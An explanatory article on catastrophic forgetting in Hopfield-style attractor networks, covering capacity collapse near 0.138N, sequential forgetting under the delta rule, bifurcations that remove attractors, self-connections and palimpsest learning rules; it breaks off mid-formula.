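# Catastrophic forgetting in attractor networks, and when attractor-based learning resists it

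## Sequential learning, attractor memories and the two kinds of sudden forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network learns something new. Such a network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The network stores what it has learned in these weights and learns by changing them. Each weight usually contributes to many memories, so changing it to store a new memory can damage old ones.

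In an attractor network, units connected in loops act on each other until their activity settles into a stable state, called an attractor. A suitable learning rule turns memories into attractors, so the network can recover a whole memory from a partial or damaged version. Because recall corrects errors in this way, attractor memories might also be expected to resist disruption by new learning. Researchers disagree about whether they do, partly because they use the same name for two kinds of sudden forgetting.

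### How the problem came to light

McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, taught a small network to add. They trained it by backpropagation, which calculates how the output error depends on each weight. Gradient descent then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network first learned the 17 sums that contain a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9), until it got them all right. McCloskey and Cohen then trained it only on the 17 sums that contain a two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100 percent to 20 within five rounds of the new training, to 1 percent after ten, and to zero after 15. In the first rounds, the network even got worse at 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets.

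People forget too, so some interference was expected. To compare their network with people, McCloskey and Cohen copied a 1959 experiment in which subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The subjects forgot the first list gradually. After the same amount of training on the second list, they still got about half of the first list right, while the network got almost none. McCloskey and Cohen tried adding units to the middle layer, changing the step size, training longer on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem. When they trained the network on both lists together, it learned every pair easily. This shows that weights that hold both lists exist, and that the loss came from the order of training.

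Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem with a different task. He used encoder networks, which must reproduce their input as their output, and presented items one after another, as in a standard recognition test with human subjects. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items once they began learning new ones, and a single round of new material was enough to cause serious forgetting. Often the output was a blend of the old item and the new one. Ratcliff also found that as a network learned more, its ability to tell studied items from unseen ones either fell or went up and down, whereas in people it improves with learning. Larger networks did not perform any better.

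The problem persists in deep networks. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes them as almost completely unable to learn continually, and traces this observation back to those early experiments.

### Stability against plasticity

Any memory that has to keep learning faces a conflict between stability, the ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity, the ability to learn more. Stephen Grossberg illustrated the loss of stability with a person who learns to recognise the word "cat", then learns "table", and can no longer recognise "cat". McCallum's doctoral thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks* (2007), places most artificial networks far towards the plastic end. Their learning rules use every available weight, including those that earlier solutions depend on, to solve the current problem as fast as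 possible.

A lookup table stores each item separately, so a new entry never disturbs an old one, but it cannot answer an input it does not contain. A network can respond sensibly to an unfamiliar input because it uses weights that other examples have already shaped. New learning affects old memories through those same shared weights. This conflict is hard to engineer away because, without shared weights, a network would lose much of its advantage over a lookup table.

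### Interference in a single linear unit

One unit with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. The unit multiplies each of the two numbers in an input by the matching weight and adds the results. With weights (1, 0), it outputs 1 for the input A = (1, 0), which is correct. It then learns to output 0 for a second input, B = (1, 1).

At the start its answer to B is 1, which is too high by 1. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a small multiple of

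(target − answer) × B.

Because the two entries of B are equal, both weights fall by the same amount. Training stops when the answer to B reaches 0, and by then the weights are (0.5, −0.5). The answer to A has dropped to 0.5, although A never appeared during this training. The weights (1, −1) would have given the correct answers to both, 1 for A and 0 for B. Gradient descent did not reach them because the error on B contains no information about A. Any two weights that add up to zero give 0 for B, and gradient descent moves straight to the nearest such pair.

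The same calculation works for inputs of any length. Training to completion on B shifts the answer to A by

(target for B − old answer to B) × (A·B) / (B·B),

where A·B is the overlap of the two inputs, the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the example this comes to −1 × 1/2. If B were (0, 1), the overlap with A would be zero and the answer to A would not move at all. If B were (1, 0.1), almost a copy of A, the shift would be −0.99 and the old answer would all but disappear, even though the weights (1, −10) still satisfy both demands. For inputs of comparable size, then, the damage grows with the overlap between them. The formula describes generalisation as well. When A and B ought to get similar answers, the shift is a benefit, because the unit improves on A without practising it.

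Training on A again after B reduces the forgetting. A second round on A moves the weights from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, −0.5), and a second round on B moves them to (0.75, −0.75), where the answer to A is 0.75. Another round on each brings that answer to 0.875. With further rounds the weights approach (1, −1), which is consistent with what McCloskey and Cohen saw when they mixed their two lists.

In a network with several layers, the last layer's inputs are the activities of the middle units, so the relevant overlap there is between those activities. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in the early 1990s that this overlap causes most catastrophic forgetting, and he proposed training methods that activate fewer middle units for each item. McCallum judges that such methods make relearning the lost material much quicker but do not, in general, prevent the loss. They can also reduce the network's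 ability to generalise, as one would expect if generalisation and interference both come from overlap.

### The Hopfield network

The best-known attractor network is the one that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. In the form given by Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, it has N units, and each unit i has a state sᵢ of either +1 or −1. Every unit connects to every other unit but not to itself. The weights are symmetric, meaning that the weight wᵢⱼ from unit j to unit i equals the weight wⱼᵢ in the other direction. With thresholds left out for simplicity, unit i receives the input

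hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ.

The update rule picks one unit at a time and sets it to +1 if its input is positive and −1 if its input is negative. This repeats until none of the units change.

They always do stop, because every state of the network has an energy,

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

with the sum running over all pairs of different units. Suppose unit i flips. Symmetry allows one to collect all the terms that contain sᵢ, and the energy then changes by 2sᵢhᵢ, where sᵢ is the state before the flip. A unit flips only when its state and its input have opposite signs, so this product is negative and the energy goes down. The network has a finite number of states, 2 to the power N, and it cannot go downhill for ever. Dehghani is careful about how far the proof reaches. Without symmetric weights there is in general no such energy. If all units update at the same moment, the network can swing back and forth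 between two states. And the low point at which it arrives may not be the memory that anyone had in mind.

Memories enter through Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units in proportion to the product of their activities. To store a set of patterns, each a list of N values pᵢ equal to +1 or −1, the rule sets

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ pⱼ,

where the sum runs over the patterns. Two units that agree in most of the patterns get a positive weight and tend to pull each other into agreement, and two units that mostly disagree get a negative one. No single weight holds a readable copy of anything.

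Suppose a network of six units stores one pattern, and one unit is flipped. The flipped unit receives input from five correct units, which together push it towards its correct value with a strength of 5/6. Each of the other units receives input from four correct units and one wrong one, a net push of 3/6 towards the value it already has, so it doesn't change when the rule updates it. The flipped unit returns to its correct value when the rule updates it, and the energy falls from about −0.83 to −2.5. The pattern is then restored, and no unit changes after that.

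With two units flipped, the correct votes still win at every unit, so those states also lead back to the pattern. That makes 22 of the 64 possible states, counting the pattern itself. Another 22 states have four or more units wrong and settle into the mirror image, the pattern with every sign reversed, which the Hebbian rule stores along with the original. The remaining 20 states have exactly three units wrong, and where they settle depends on which unit updates first. The pattern and its mirror image are attractors. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that settle into it, and the size of the basin determines how damaged a cue can be before recall fails.

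Larger networks can store several patterns at once. In Dehghani's simulation, a network of 400 units stored 18 random patterns and fully recovered one of them from a cue with 28 percent of its units flipped. During recall, the other 17 patterns also contribute to each unit's input. This interference, called crosstalk, is small as long as the patterns are few and dissimilar. Storing patterns together also creates spurious attractors, which are stable states that were never stored, such as the state in which each unit takes its majority value across three memories. McCallum started a network of 100 units with four stored patterns from 5,000 random states. Between 14 and 19 percent of the runs ended in each stored pattern, and 31 percent ended in spurious attractors.

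A stable state is not enough to make a memory. McCallum gives the example of a 100-unit network in which every weight is −1. Every state with exactly half the units at +1 is stable, which makes about 10²⁹ stable states, so any list of such patterns counts as "stored" before the network has learned anything. If a single unit is flipped from −1 to +1, the network can settle into any of 51 different states, depending on which unit updates first. These states have almost no basin of attraction. A count of stable patterns is therefore weak evidence of memory unless someone has also tested recall from damaged cues.

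### Overload and sequential forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting in a Hopfield network can mean either overload or sequential forgetting. McCallum calls the first "catastrophic capacity" and the second "catastrophic plasticity".

Overload happens when a network has to store more patterns than its capacity, which is roughly 0.14N for Hebbian learning of random patterns in a network of N units. McCallum added random patterns one by one to a Hebbian network of 100 units and averaged the results over 100 runs. After 18 patterns, only about half were stable, and the number of stable patterns kept falling as more were added. The newest patterns were lost along with the oldest, because Hebbian weights are a sum over all the patterns and do not depend on the order in which they were learned. Every pattern is therefore subject to interference from all the others, whether they were learned before or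 after it. Training on all the patterns at once would have produced the same weights and the same losses.

Sequential learning can make a network forget old patterns even when it has capacity to spare. McCallum showed this with the delta rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error, as gradient descent did with the linear unit above. In a Hopfield network, the rule trains each unit to predict its own state from the states of the others. A network of 64 units learned 44 patterns until all were stable, and then learned 20 more, one at a time, without revisiting the first 44. A single new pattern made many of the old ones unstable, and the later ones destabilized nearly all the rest. The delta rule can make up to 2N patterns stable, if one accepts very small basins, so 45 patterns in 64 units are far below its limit. The old patterns were lost because the rule adjusted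 the weights to fit only the current pattern.

Training the same network on all the material together shows whether it forgot because of the order of training or because it ran out of capacity. In McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, the old material survived joint training, so the forgetting was sequential. A Hopfield network that stores its patterns by the Hebbian sum is unaffected by training order and may look robust as long as it stays below capacity. Under the delta rule, it can store far more patterns, but each new one it learns can disrupt the old ones. Claims that Hopfield networks resist forgetting and that they forget catastrophically can therefore both be correct, depending on the learning rule and the number of patterns stored.

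Forgetting caused by similar patterns is somewhat harder to classify. If a Hebbian network stores three versions of a checkerboard, each with a few squares changed at random, at least two versions agree with the plain checkerboard at nearly every square, so the majority pulls the altered squares back to their original values. The plain checkerboard, which was never in the training set, becomes an attractor with a large basin, and the three versions are lost. McCallum treats this as a third cause, "catastrophic correlation". The patterns are lost because they overlap, as with the linear unit. The order of training makes no difference, as in overload, but the loss sets in after three patterns in a network that could hold many more random ones.

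### Stable activity and stable weights

An attractor network can repair a damaged cue, but this does not mean it can repair the effects of new learning. Recall and learning are separate processes, although both take the form of a descent. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes recall as gradient-like descent on an energy landscape. During recall, the states of the units change and the weights stay fixed. Learning changes the weights, and because the weights define the energy, it also changes the shape of the landscape. The proof that the network always comes to rest assumes fixed weights, so it does not guarantee that the resting states will be the same after further learning.

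Storing new patterns can destroy an old attractor by making the margin of one of its units negative. A pattern p is stable when the input hᵢ to every unit has the same sign as the unit's value pᵢ, so that the product pᵢhᵢ, called the unit's margin, is positive. In a large Hebbian network that stores only p, each margin is close to 1. Adding a second pattern q changes the margin of unit i by about m × pᵢqᵢ, where m is the overlap between the two patterns, the sum of the products pᵢqᵢ divided by N. If m is positive, the margin grows where the patterns agree and shrinks where they differ. If three new patterns each have an overlap of 0.4 with p and all differ from p at the same unit, they lower that unit's margin by about 1.2, from about 1 to about −0.2. Even when the network starts exactly at p, the unit then flips and the activity drifts away. The energy falls with each flip, as the proof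 requires, and the network settles in some other state.

Margins give some protection, because the weights can shift a little without moving the attractor at all, as long as the margins stay positive. The output of a linear unit, by contrast, changes with any weight shift along its input. But this protection comes from the threshold in the update rule, so a network without loops has it too if its output units have thresholds. Settling also doesn't restore lost margin. The dynamics update the units' states, so they can correct a flipped unit in a cue, but they don't reverse a shift in the weights. For old attractors to survive a long run of new learning, something other than settling has to keep the weight changes from using up their margins.

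Researchers disagree about what that something could be and whether attractor networks have it. Some hold that these networks forget as abruptly as any others, because the whole set of memories collapses at a sharp limit and a small change in weights can make an attractor vanish suddenly. Others favor limiting the strength of connections, so that old memories fade gradually as new ones arrive. Some learning rules store only the residual, the part of a new pattern that the network does not already predict, and their supporters argue that this preserves existing memories. Another approach has the network revisit old memories while it learns, using either stored examples or patterns it generates itself. Different memories can also be given different connections to reduce interference between them. Experiments that train attractor networks on one task after another have tested several of these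 ideas, but where old tasks survived, it is still unclear whether the attractors or the learning rule preserved them.

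## The view that attractor networks forget as abruptly as other networks

The argument that attractors don't by themselves protect against forgetting rests on two facts about Hopfield networks. As a network stores more patterns, recall stays almost perfect up to a sharp limit, then fails for all of them at once. Even well below that limit, a tiny change in the weights can completely remove a single attractor.

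### Crosstalk in a Hebbian network

Suppose a Hebbian network of N units stores P random patterns and sits exactly at one of them, p. With the effects of all the other patterns added up, the margin of unit i is about

1 + Σ m_q pᵢqᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other patterns q, and m_q is the overlap of q with p. The 1 is the signal, the contribution of p itself. The sum is the crosstalk. For random patterns, each overlap is an average of N random signs, so it has mean zero and variance 1/N. In a network of 1,000 units a typical overlap is about 0.03, and one such term does no harm. But P − 1 of them add up to a random number with a variance of about P/N, and when there are many patterns this number closely follows a normal distribution. From this, Dehghani estimates the chance that crosstalk outweighs the signal at a given unit:

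Φ(−1/√(P/N)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The ratio P/N is the network's load.

With 1,000 units and 100 patterns, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.32, so it must go 3.2 standard deviations in the wrong direction to flip a unit. The probability of that is 0.08 percent, or 0.8 wrong units per pattern on average. With 138 patterns, the probability is 0.36 percent, or about 3.6 wrong units. These numbers show no sign of a collapse. Even at 200 patterns, the formula gives only about 13 wrong units.

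### Why recall collapses near 0.138N

The formula covers only the first update. Once some units have flipped, they change the input to all the others. They weaken the signal, because the state no longer matches p everywhere. They also strengthen the crosstalk, because each unit flipped in the direction the other patterns pushed it, so the new state resembles those patterns slightly more than p did.

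The physicists Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky worked out in 1985 where this feedback leads. In the equations that Dehghani gives, m is the overlap between p and the state in which the network settles, and V is the variance of the crosstalk in that state. A unit is wrong when the crosstalk outweighs a signal of size m, so

m = 1 − 2Φ(−m/√V).

V depends on how many units are close to flipping. A small extra push on every unit flips those with margins near zero, and their flips come back to the network as a further push, C times as large as the first, where

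C = √(2/(πV)) exp(−m²/(2V)).

This is twice the density of margins at zero (twice, because a flip changes a unit's state by 2). The second push causes a third, C² times as large as the first, and so on, and the series adds up to 1/(1 − C). The standard deviation of the crosstalk grows by this factor:

√V = √(P/N) / (1 − C).

Writing x for m/√(2V) turns the three equations into one,

√(2P/N) = erf(x)/x − (2/√π) exp(−x²),

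where erf(x) stands for 1 − 2Φ(−x√2). Whatever the value of x, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.525, which it reaches near x = 1.51. The load therefore cannot exceed 0.525²/2, or about 0.138. Above that, the equations have no solution in which the network still overlaps with p.

For 1,000 units and 100 patterns, feedback only raises the expected number of wrong units from 0.8 to 1.0. With 138 patterns, it raises the number from 3.6 to about 16, or about 1.6 percent of the units. *Combining high-performance hardware, cloud computing, and deep learning frameworks* (Vavilala, 2020) gives a similar figure, 1.5 percent, as the most one should see below the limit. With 200 patterns, a single pass through the network would still get nearly every unit right, but if the network keeps updating, it drifts away from p altogether. The same feedback loops that repair damaged cues at low load make the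 failure abrupt at high load.

The figure of 0.138 applies to very large networks that use the Hebbian sum to store random patterns with equal chances of +1 and −1. In Dehghani's simulations of finite networks, which started from cues with 10 percent of the units flipped, the fall was more gradual. Other learning rules have different limits, some close to N patterns. Changing the units can also move the limit. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) puts it at about 0.13 for one network of graded units and reports that adding gates extends recall beyond it.

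All the patterns fail together because they come from the same random source and the Hebbian sum gives each the same strength. Each therefore has crosstalk of the same variance and the same limit. In a small network, some patterns happen to overlap with the rest more than others do, which is why McCallum's network of 100 units lost its patterns over a range of loads. As N grows, these differences average out and the range narrows, so a very large network just under the limit can lose all its patterns when a few percent more are added.

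Cohen and Lengyel (2025), in *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks*, found the same all-or-none behaviour under quite different assumptions. Their units have graded activities, and an optimiser finds the smallest weights that make every pattern a resting state. Such weights exist for up to about N patterns. But at some lower number, which depends on the patterns and on how the units respond to input, all the resting states become unstable, and the slightest noise drives the network away from them. Total collapse can therefore happen without the Hebbian sum, but it does depend on treating all the patterns alike. Palimpsest networks avoid it by storing recent patterns more strongly than old ones.

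### How a single attractor disappears

New learning can also remove one attractor from a network that is far below its storage capacity. In a network with graded units, this typically happens through a saddle-node bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a network's resting states that occurs when the weights pass a critical value.

An attractor lies at the bottom of a valley in the energy landscape. A ridge separates it from the next valley, and the lowest point on the ridge is called a saddle. Activity placed exactly on the saddle would stay there, but the slightest disturbance sends it down one side or the other. Learning reshapes the landscape and can move the attractor and the saddle towards each other.

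The simplest equation with this behaviour is

dy/dt = a − y²,

where y is the activity along the line joining the attractor and the pass, and a stands for the weights. When a is 1, the activity can rest at y = 1 or at y = −1. Near y = 1 it returns after a small push in either direction, so this is the attractor. Near y = −1 a small push grows, so this is the pass. If learning lowers a to 0.25, the two resting points move to 0.5 and −0.5, and at 0.01 they are at 0.1 and −0.1. At a = 0 they merge. When a is below zero, y falls wherever it starts, and activity that begins at the old memory runs on until it reaches some other attractor.

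Given an exact cue, the network recalls the memory until the merger and cannot recall it afterwards. Testing recall from damaged cues gives some warning. The pass lies on the edge of the basin, so as it approaches the attractor, ever smaller errors in the cue are enough to send the network elsewhere. Settling also slows down, because activity returns to the attractor at a rate proportional to √a.

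The collapse at 0.138N has the same form. Below this limit, two values of x solve the equation. The larger corresponds to the memory, and the smaller to an unstable state that resembles the pattern less. As the load rises, the two solutions approach each other, and at the limit they merge and disappear.

### Forgetting in an 81-unit network

Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, followed attractors through such events while a network was learning. Their network has 81 graded units with symmetric weights and no self-connections. Each unit obeys

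dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + 0.3 Σⱼ F(wᵢⱼ) F(xⱼ) + 30 Iᵢ(t),

where I(t) is the training pattern on show at time t, and F is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The weights change at the same time, according to

dwᵢⱼ/dt = (−wᵢⱼ + F(xᵢ) F(xⱼ)) / 300.

The product in the second equation implements Hebbian learning. The term −wᵢⱼ makes the weights decay, unlike in the Hebbian sum. The training input is strong enough to fix the sign of every unit, so each weight becomes a running average over recent patterns, and older contributions shrink by 63 percent every 300 time units.

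Essex and colleagues trained the network on six random patterns, presenting each for 12 time units in a fixed cycle that repeated until t = 6,000. To test its memory at a given moment, they froze the weights, switched off the input and searched for resting states, starting from the six patterns, slightly altered versions of them and 1,000 random states. They counted an attractor as a true memory if the network reached it from one training pattern and its altered versions, as a blend if it reached it from several patterns, and as spurious if it reached it from none.

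At the start of training, the only attractor was the state with all activities at zero. At t = 6.5 this state became unstable and two new attractors appeared, one on each side of it. Saddle-node bifurcations then added more attractors at about t = 22.9 and t = 35.9. Each attractor has a mirror image, so they appear and disappear in pairs.

Attractors also vanished in pairs while the network was still training on the same six patterns. Between t = 508.9 and t = 509.0, two attractors merged with their saddles and disappeared. Beforehand, the speed of return to each attractor had dropped towards zero, as expected before a saddle-node bifurcation. Pattern 5 had its own attractor at t = 500, but by t = 2,000 it no longer did, and the network responded to it with a blend of four patterns. At the end of training, five of the eight attractors belonged to training patterns, and pattern 5 still shared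 one. A second set of six random patterns, drawn in the same way, gave six separate memories. Six patterns in 81 units is a load of 0.074, little more than half the Hebbian limit. However, that limit is for units with two states, and Essex and colleagues do not know the capacity of their own network.

The 81-unit network has 3,240 independent weights, too many to map every combination at which an attractor appears or disappears. A three-unit network has only three, so Essex and colleagues could plot all of these combinations as a surface in three dimensions and trace the path of the weights during learning. Inside the surface, the zero state is the only attractor, while outside it the zero state is unstable and there are two attractors. The weights first crossed to the outside at about t = 48, when the two attractors appeared. The next pattern in the cycle pushed them back inside at about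 t = 52, and both attractors vanished. At about t = 79 the weights left the enclosed region permanently, and two attractors formed in new places.

This small network shows that learning one pattern can destroy attractors formed by learning earlier ones. It is a weaker example of sudden loss, because the two attractors disappear in a pitchfork bifurcation, gradually merging into the zero state instead of each colliding with a saddle. The network also never had more than two attractors for its three patterns, so it had not learned its task when it forgot.

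In the experiment closest to ordinary catastrophic forgetting, Essex and colleagues trained the 81-unit network fully on one set of patterns until t = 6,000, then switched to a new set. They followed one true memory from the first set and its spurious mirror image. Each of the two attractors had come close to a saddle by t = 6,060, merged with it at about t = 6,065, and was gone by t = 6,066. The network had by then seen the new patterns for only about 65 time units, and the decay rate implies that the old weights had lost about 20 percent of their strength.

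### How far one cause explains both

Essex and colleagues conclude that forgetting within a task and forgetting after a switch of tasks are the same phenomenon. In both cases, they argue, the weights cross a boundary at which an attractor disappears. Part of this is true almost by definition. In a smooth network whose activity always comes to rest, an attractor to which activity returns exponentially fast survives any small enough change in the weights. It can disappear only at a bifurcation, whatever the learning rule or the size of the network.

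The experiments also show how early and how suddenly this can happen, but only for very few memories. In the two-task test, Essex and colleagues tracked a single true memory. For forgetting within one task, they mapped part of the boundary in the 81-unit network at a point where attractors appeared, and inferred that the weights later cross such boundaries in the other direction. They leave a full numerical proof to future work.

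A network can also forget without a bifurcation. If the edge of a basin moves past a stored pattern, the pattern will lead to a different attractor, even though its old one still exists. By Essex and colleagues' own test, that memory would be lost.

The learning rule limits the conclusion more than the size of the network does. Because the weights decay, the network would eventually have forgotten the first task anyway. By t = 8,000, when training on the second task stopped, only about 0.1 percent of the old weights remained. A rule without decay, or one that kept returning to the old patterns, would move the weights along a different path, which might not cross the same boundaries. The experiment also did not test training on both sets together. Two sets of six patterns would give a load of 0.148, slightly above the Hebbian limit, so the network might have been unable to hold both, whatever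 the order of training.

Essex and colleagues also did not train a network without attractors for comparison, so their results show that attractor networks can forget abruptly, but not that they do so as abruptly as other networks. Evidence from other learning rules is mixed. Robins and McCallum found in 1998 that later batches of patterns wiped out earlier ones in Hopfield networks, while attractor networks have retained old tasks in some benchmark tests. The bifurcation analysis does show that having attractors is not enough to prevent forgetting.

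### Self-connections and recall at any load

One group disputes the collapse at 0.138N. The usual Hopfield network leaves out connections from a unit to itself. Mattia, Vinci and Galluzzi (2025) report in a conference abstract, *Beyond catastrophic forgetting in associative networks with self-interactions*, that if a network keeps these connections, its stored patterns "act as robust associative memories for any memory load". Vinci, Galluzzi and Mattia (2025) give the details in a preprint with the same title. In simulations of 500 graded units with very steep responses, networks that started from a stored pattern stayed almost exactly there at loads of up to 1 pattern per unit, whereas the same networks without self-connections collapsed near 0.14.

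The margins show why. For a unit's connection to itself, the Hebbian rule gives a weight of P/N, because pᵢ × pᵢ is 1 for every pattern. When the unit has its correct value, this raises the average margin from 1 to 1 + P/N, while the variance of the crosstalk stays at P/N. The chance that the unit flips on the first update is then

Φ(−(1 + P/N)/√(P/N)),

which is never more than 2.3 percent, however many patterns the network stores.

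But a self-connection reinforces whatever value the unit has, even a wrong one. If the unit starts with the wrong value, the average push towards the correct one falls from 1 to 1 − P/N, so it favours the wrong value when the load, P/N, exceeds 1. Rocchi, Saad and Tantari (2017), in *High storage capacity in the Hopfield model with auto-interactions*, derived the probabilities for both cases in networks of two-state units. For 1,000 units and a cue with a single error, their formulas give the following values for one update. Without self-connections, a wrong unit is exactly as likely to stay wrong as a correct one is to flip.

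| Patterns stored | Correct unit flips, no self-connections | Correct unit flips, with self-connections | Wrong unit stays wrong, with self-connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 138 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 200 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 500 | 8% | 1.7% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 24% | 1.7% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 38% | 0.03% | 99.8% |

At very high loads, then, a stored pattern stays intact because the network hardly changes anything. Rocchi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that random states the network has never stored are also likely to be resting states in this regime. In their own simulations of networks with 100 and 500 units, flipping a single unit prevented the network from recovering the pattern when P was far larger than N. They also calculate that if ten units are flipped in a network of 100, there are still ten errors after the update,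 mostly in the same units. They conclude that such resting states are of limited use as memories.

Vinci and colleagues report the opposite about basins. In their networks of 1,000 units, recall survived the flipping of nearly half the units in the cue, almost regardless of load. The disagreement may come from what they count as recall. Their test requires the final overlap with the pattern to exceed 5√(v/N), where N is the number of units and v measures the overlaps with all the other patterns and is about 1 for a randomly damaged cue. For 1,000 units, the threshold is therefore about 0.16. A cue with 42 percent of its units flipped already has an overlap of 0.16, so it would pass even if the network corrected nothing. The network does correct some errors at moderate loads, but only weakly. By Rocchi and colleagues' formulas, one update of a network with 500 patterns turns a cue with 400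 wrong units into a state with about 360. Counting the units that the network restores would test the claim better.

Other findings by Vinci and colleagues suggest that self-connections stabilise states indiscriminately. Blends of three patterns become unstable at moderate loads but stable again above a load of about 0.3, and blends of more patterns also become stable as the load rises. From random starting states, the networks settled in states that resembled no stored pattern. As Vinci and colleagues acknowledge, Kanter and Sompolinsky found in 1987 that self-connections keep patterns stable beyond the usual limit but shrink their basins to nothing at high load.

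Self-connections may help just above the usual limit. At 200 patterns, the first update would still correct 96 percent of isolated errors, and Vavilala cites earlier work in which self-connections improved recall, especially in noisy networks. At higher loads, the network avoids collapse mainly by losing the error correction that made its attractors useful as memories. Every self-connection also has the weight P/N whichever patterns the network has stored, so these connections hold no information about any particular memory that new learning might otherwise erase.

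## The view that limited synapses make forgetting gradual

A plain Hebbian network keeps adding patterns to its weights at full strength, and at about 0.138N patterns all its memories fail together. In the mid-1980s several physicists proposed that this accumulation causes the collapse. If the weights decay, or cannot exceed some maximum size, the network should lose its oldest memories first and keep learning indefinitely. Nadal, Toulouse and colleagues (1988), in *Neural networks*, call such a network a palimpsest because new patterns erase older ones, and they compare its behaviour to human short-term memory.

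### Two rules from 1986

Nadal, Toulouse, Changeux and Dehaene published the first rule in 1986. Their network stores each new pattern slightly more strongly than the one before, by a constant factor, so recent patterns always outweigh old ones. Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse (1986), in *Solvable models of working memories*, restated the rule in a form that keeps the weights from growing. Before adding a pattern p, the network multiplies every weight by a number d just below 1:

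wᵢⱼ ← d wᵢⱼ + (1/N) pᵢ pⱼ.

The two versions recall exactly the same memories because each unit responds only to the sign of its input, which stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. In the original version, the weights grow exponentially, much faster than in a plain Hebbian network, yet the network does not collapse. Unlimited growth alone therefore does not cause collapse. The network avoids overload by storing old patterns more weakly than new ones, and limiting the weights is one way to do that.

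Giorgio Parisi's rule, from the same year, imposes such a limit. In the version used by Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026) in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, each new pattern adds pᵢpⱼ/√N to the weight, and any weight that passes A or −A is set back to that bound. They set A to 0.4, which earlier work had found to be about optimal. In a network of 1,000 units, each step is then about 0.03, so 13 steps in the same direction take a weight from zero to its bound. Further steps in that direction have no effect, but a step in the opposite direction still changes the weight. The newest pattern can therefore change most of the weights, while the bounds gradually erase the traces of earlier patterns.

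### How a decaying memory fades

The decay rule is the easier of the two to analyse. Let the age k of a pattern be the number of patterns the network has learned since. The network has multiplied that pattern's contribution by d a total of k times, so in the margin of each unit its signal is dᵏ instead of 1. The other patterns contribute crosstalk, and their strengths shrink in the same way. After a long stream of random patterns, the variance of the crosstalk is about

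(1/N)(1 + d² + d⁴ + …) = 1/(N(1 − d²)).

This sum does not grow as learning continues, because each new pattern adds about as much variance as the decay removes. Dividing the signal by the standard deviation of the crosstalk gives the signal-to-noise ratio of a pattern of age k:

dᵏ √(N(1 − d²)).

For N = 1,000 and d = 0.99, the square root is about 4.5. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many of the 1,000 units would flip in the first update if the network started exactly at the pattern. The estimate uses the normal distribution, as for the plain network.

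| Patterns learned since | Signal | Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong units after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 0.004 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.6 | 51 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 275 |

A plain Hebbian network also has a ratio of 2.7 at its limit of 138 patterns. In the decaying network, a pattern's ratio falls to 2.7 after the network stores about 50 more patterns. Patterns reach this ratio one at a time, oldest first, so the network never loses them all at once.

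The noise is the same whichever pattern the network tries to recall. *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (2026) finds the same for Parisi's rule, where old memories disappear because their signal fades while the interference stays constant. It also finds that a larger bound A makes memories last longer but adds noise. A rough calculation shows why. Over a long stream of patterns, each weight wanders at random between its bounds and becomes about equally likely to be anywhere in that range, so its standard deviation is A/√3. The newest pattern then has a signal-to-noise ratio of about √3/A, or 4.3 when A is 0.4, which is close to the value for d = 0.99. Doubling A would halve this ratio, but the weights would retain traces of old patterns for longer because a random walk takes about four times as long to cross a range twice as wide.

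Forgetting is gradual only across the whole set of memories, because each memory fails suddenly. In Mézard and colleagues' theory, the network recalls the oldest retrievable pattern with an overlap of about 0.97 but cannot recall slightly older ones at all. *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* cites simulations of Parisi's rule in which a pattern's basin of attraction shrank exponentially with its age, so a damaged cue stops retrieving the pattern long before an exact one does.

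### The price in capacity

To find the exact limit, Mézard and colleagues extended the theory behind the 0.138N limit to patterns of unequal strength. Feedback from flipped units, whose strength is again C, now amplifies the crosstalk of each pattern by an amount that depends on the pattern's age j, and the total variance becomes

V = (1/N) Σ d²ʲ/(1 − C dʲ)².

For 1,000 units and d = 0.99, solving these equations gives about 48 recallable patterns, little more than a third of the 138 that plain storage allows. The best d, about 0.992, raises the capacity only to about 49 and gives the newest pattern a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4.1. Mézard and colleagues' simulations, with up to 320 units, gave a somewhat higher capacity of (0.059 ± 0.005)N. Parisi's rule does about as well. In Marinari and colleagues' simulations, bounded networks could still recall about 0.05N patterns however many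 they had learned. Adding a "dreaming" phase, in which the network weakens states it reaches from random starts, roughly tripled that number. They counted a pattern as recalled if the network started exactly on it and ended with no more than 2 percent of the units changed, so their figures don't measure recall from damaged cues.

The simple signal-to-noise formula explains most of this loss. Suppose recall requires a ratio of at least x. Plain storage can then hold N/x² patterns. With the best choice of d, the newest pattern starts at √e times x, or 1.65x, and fades to x after

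N/(e x²)

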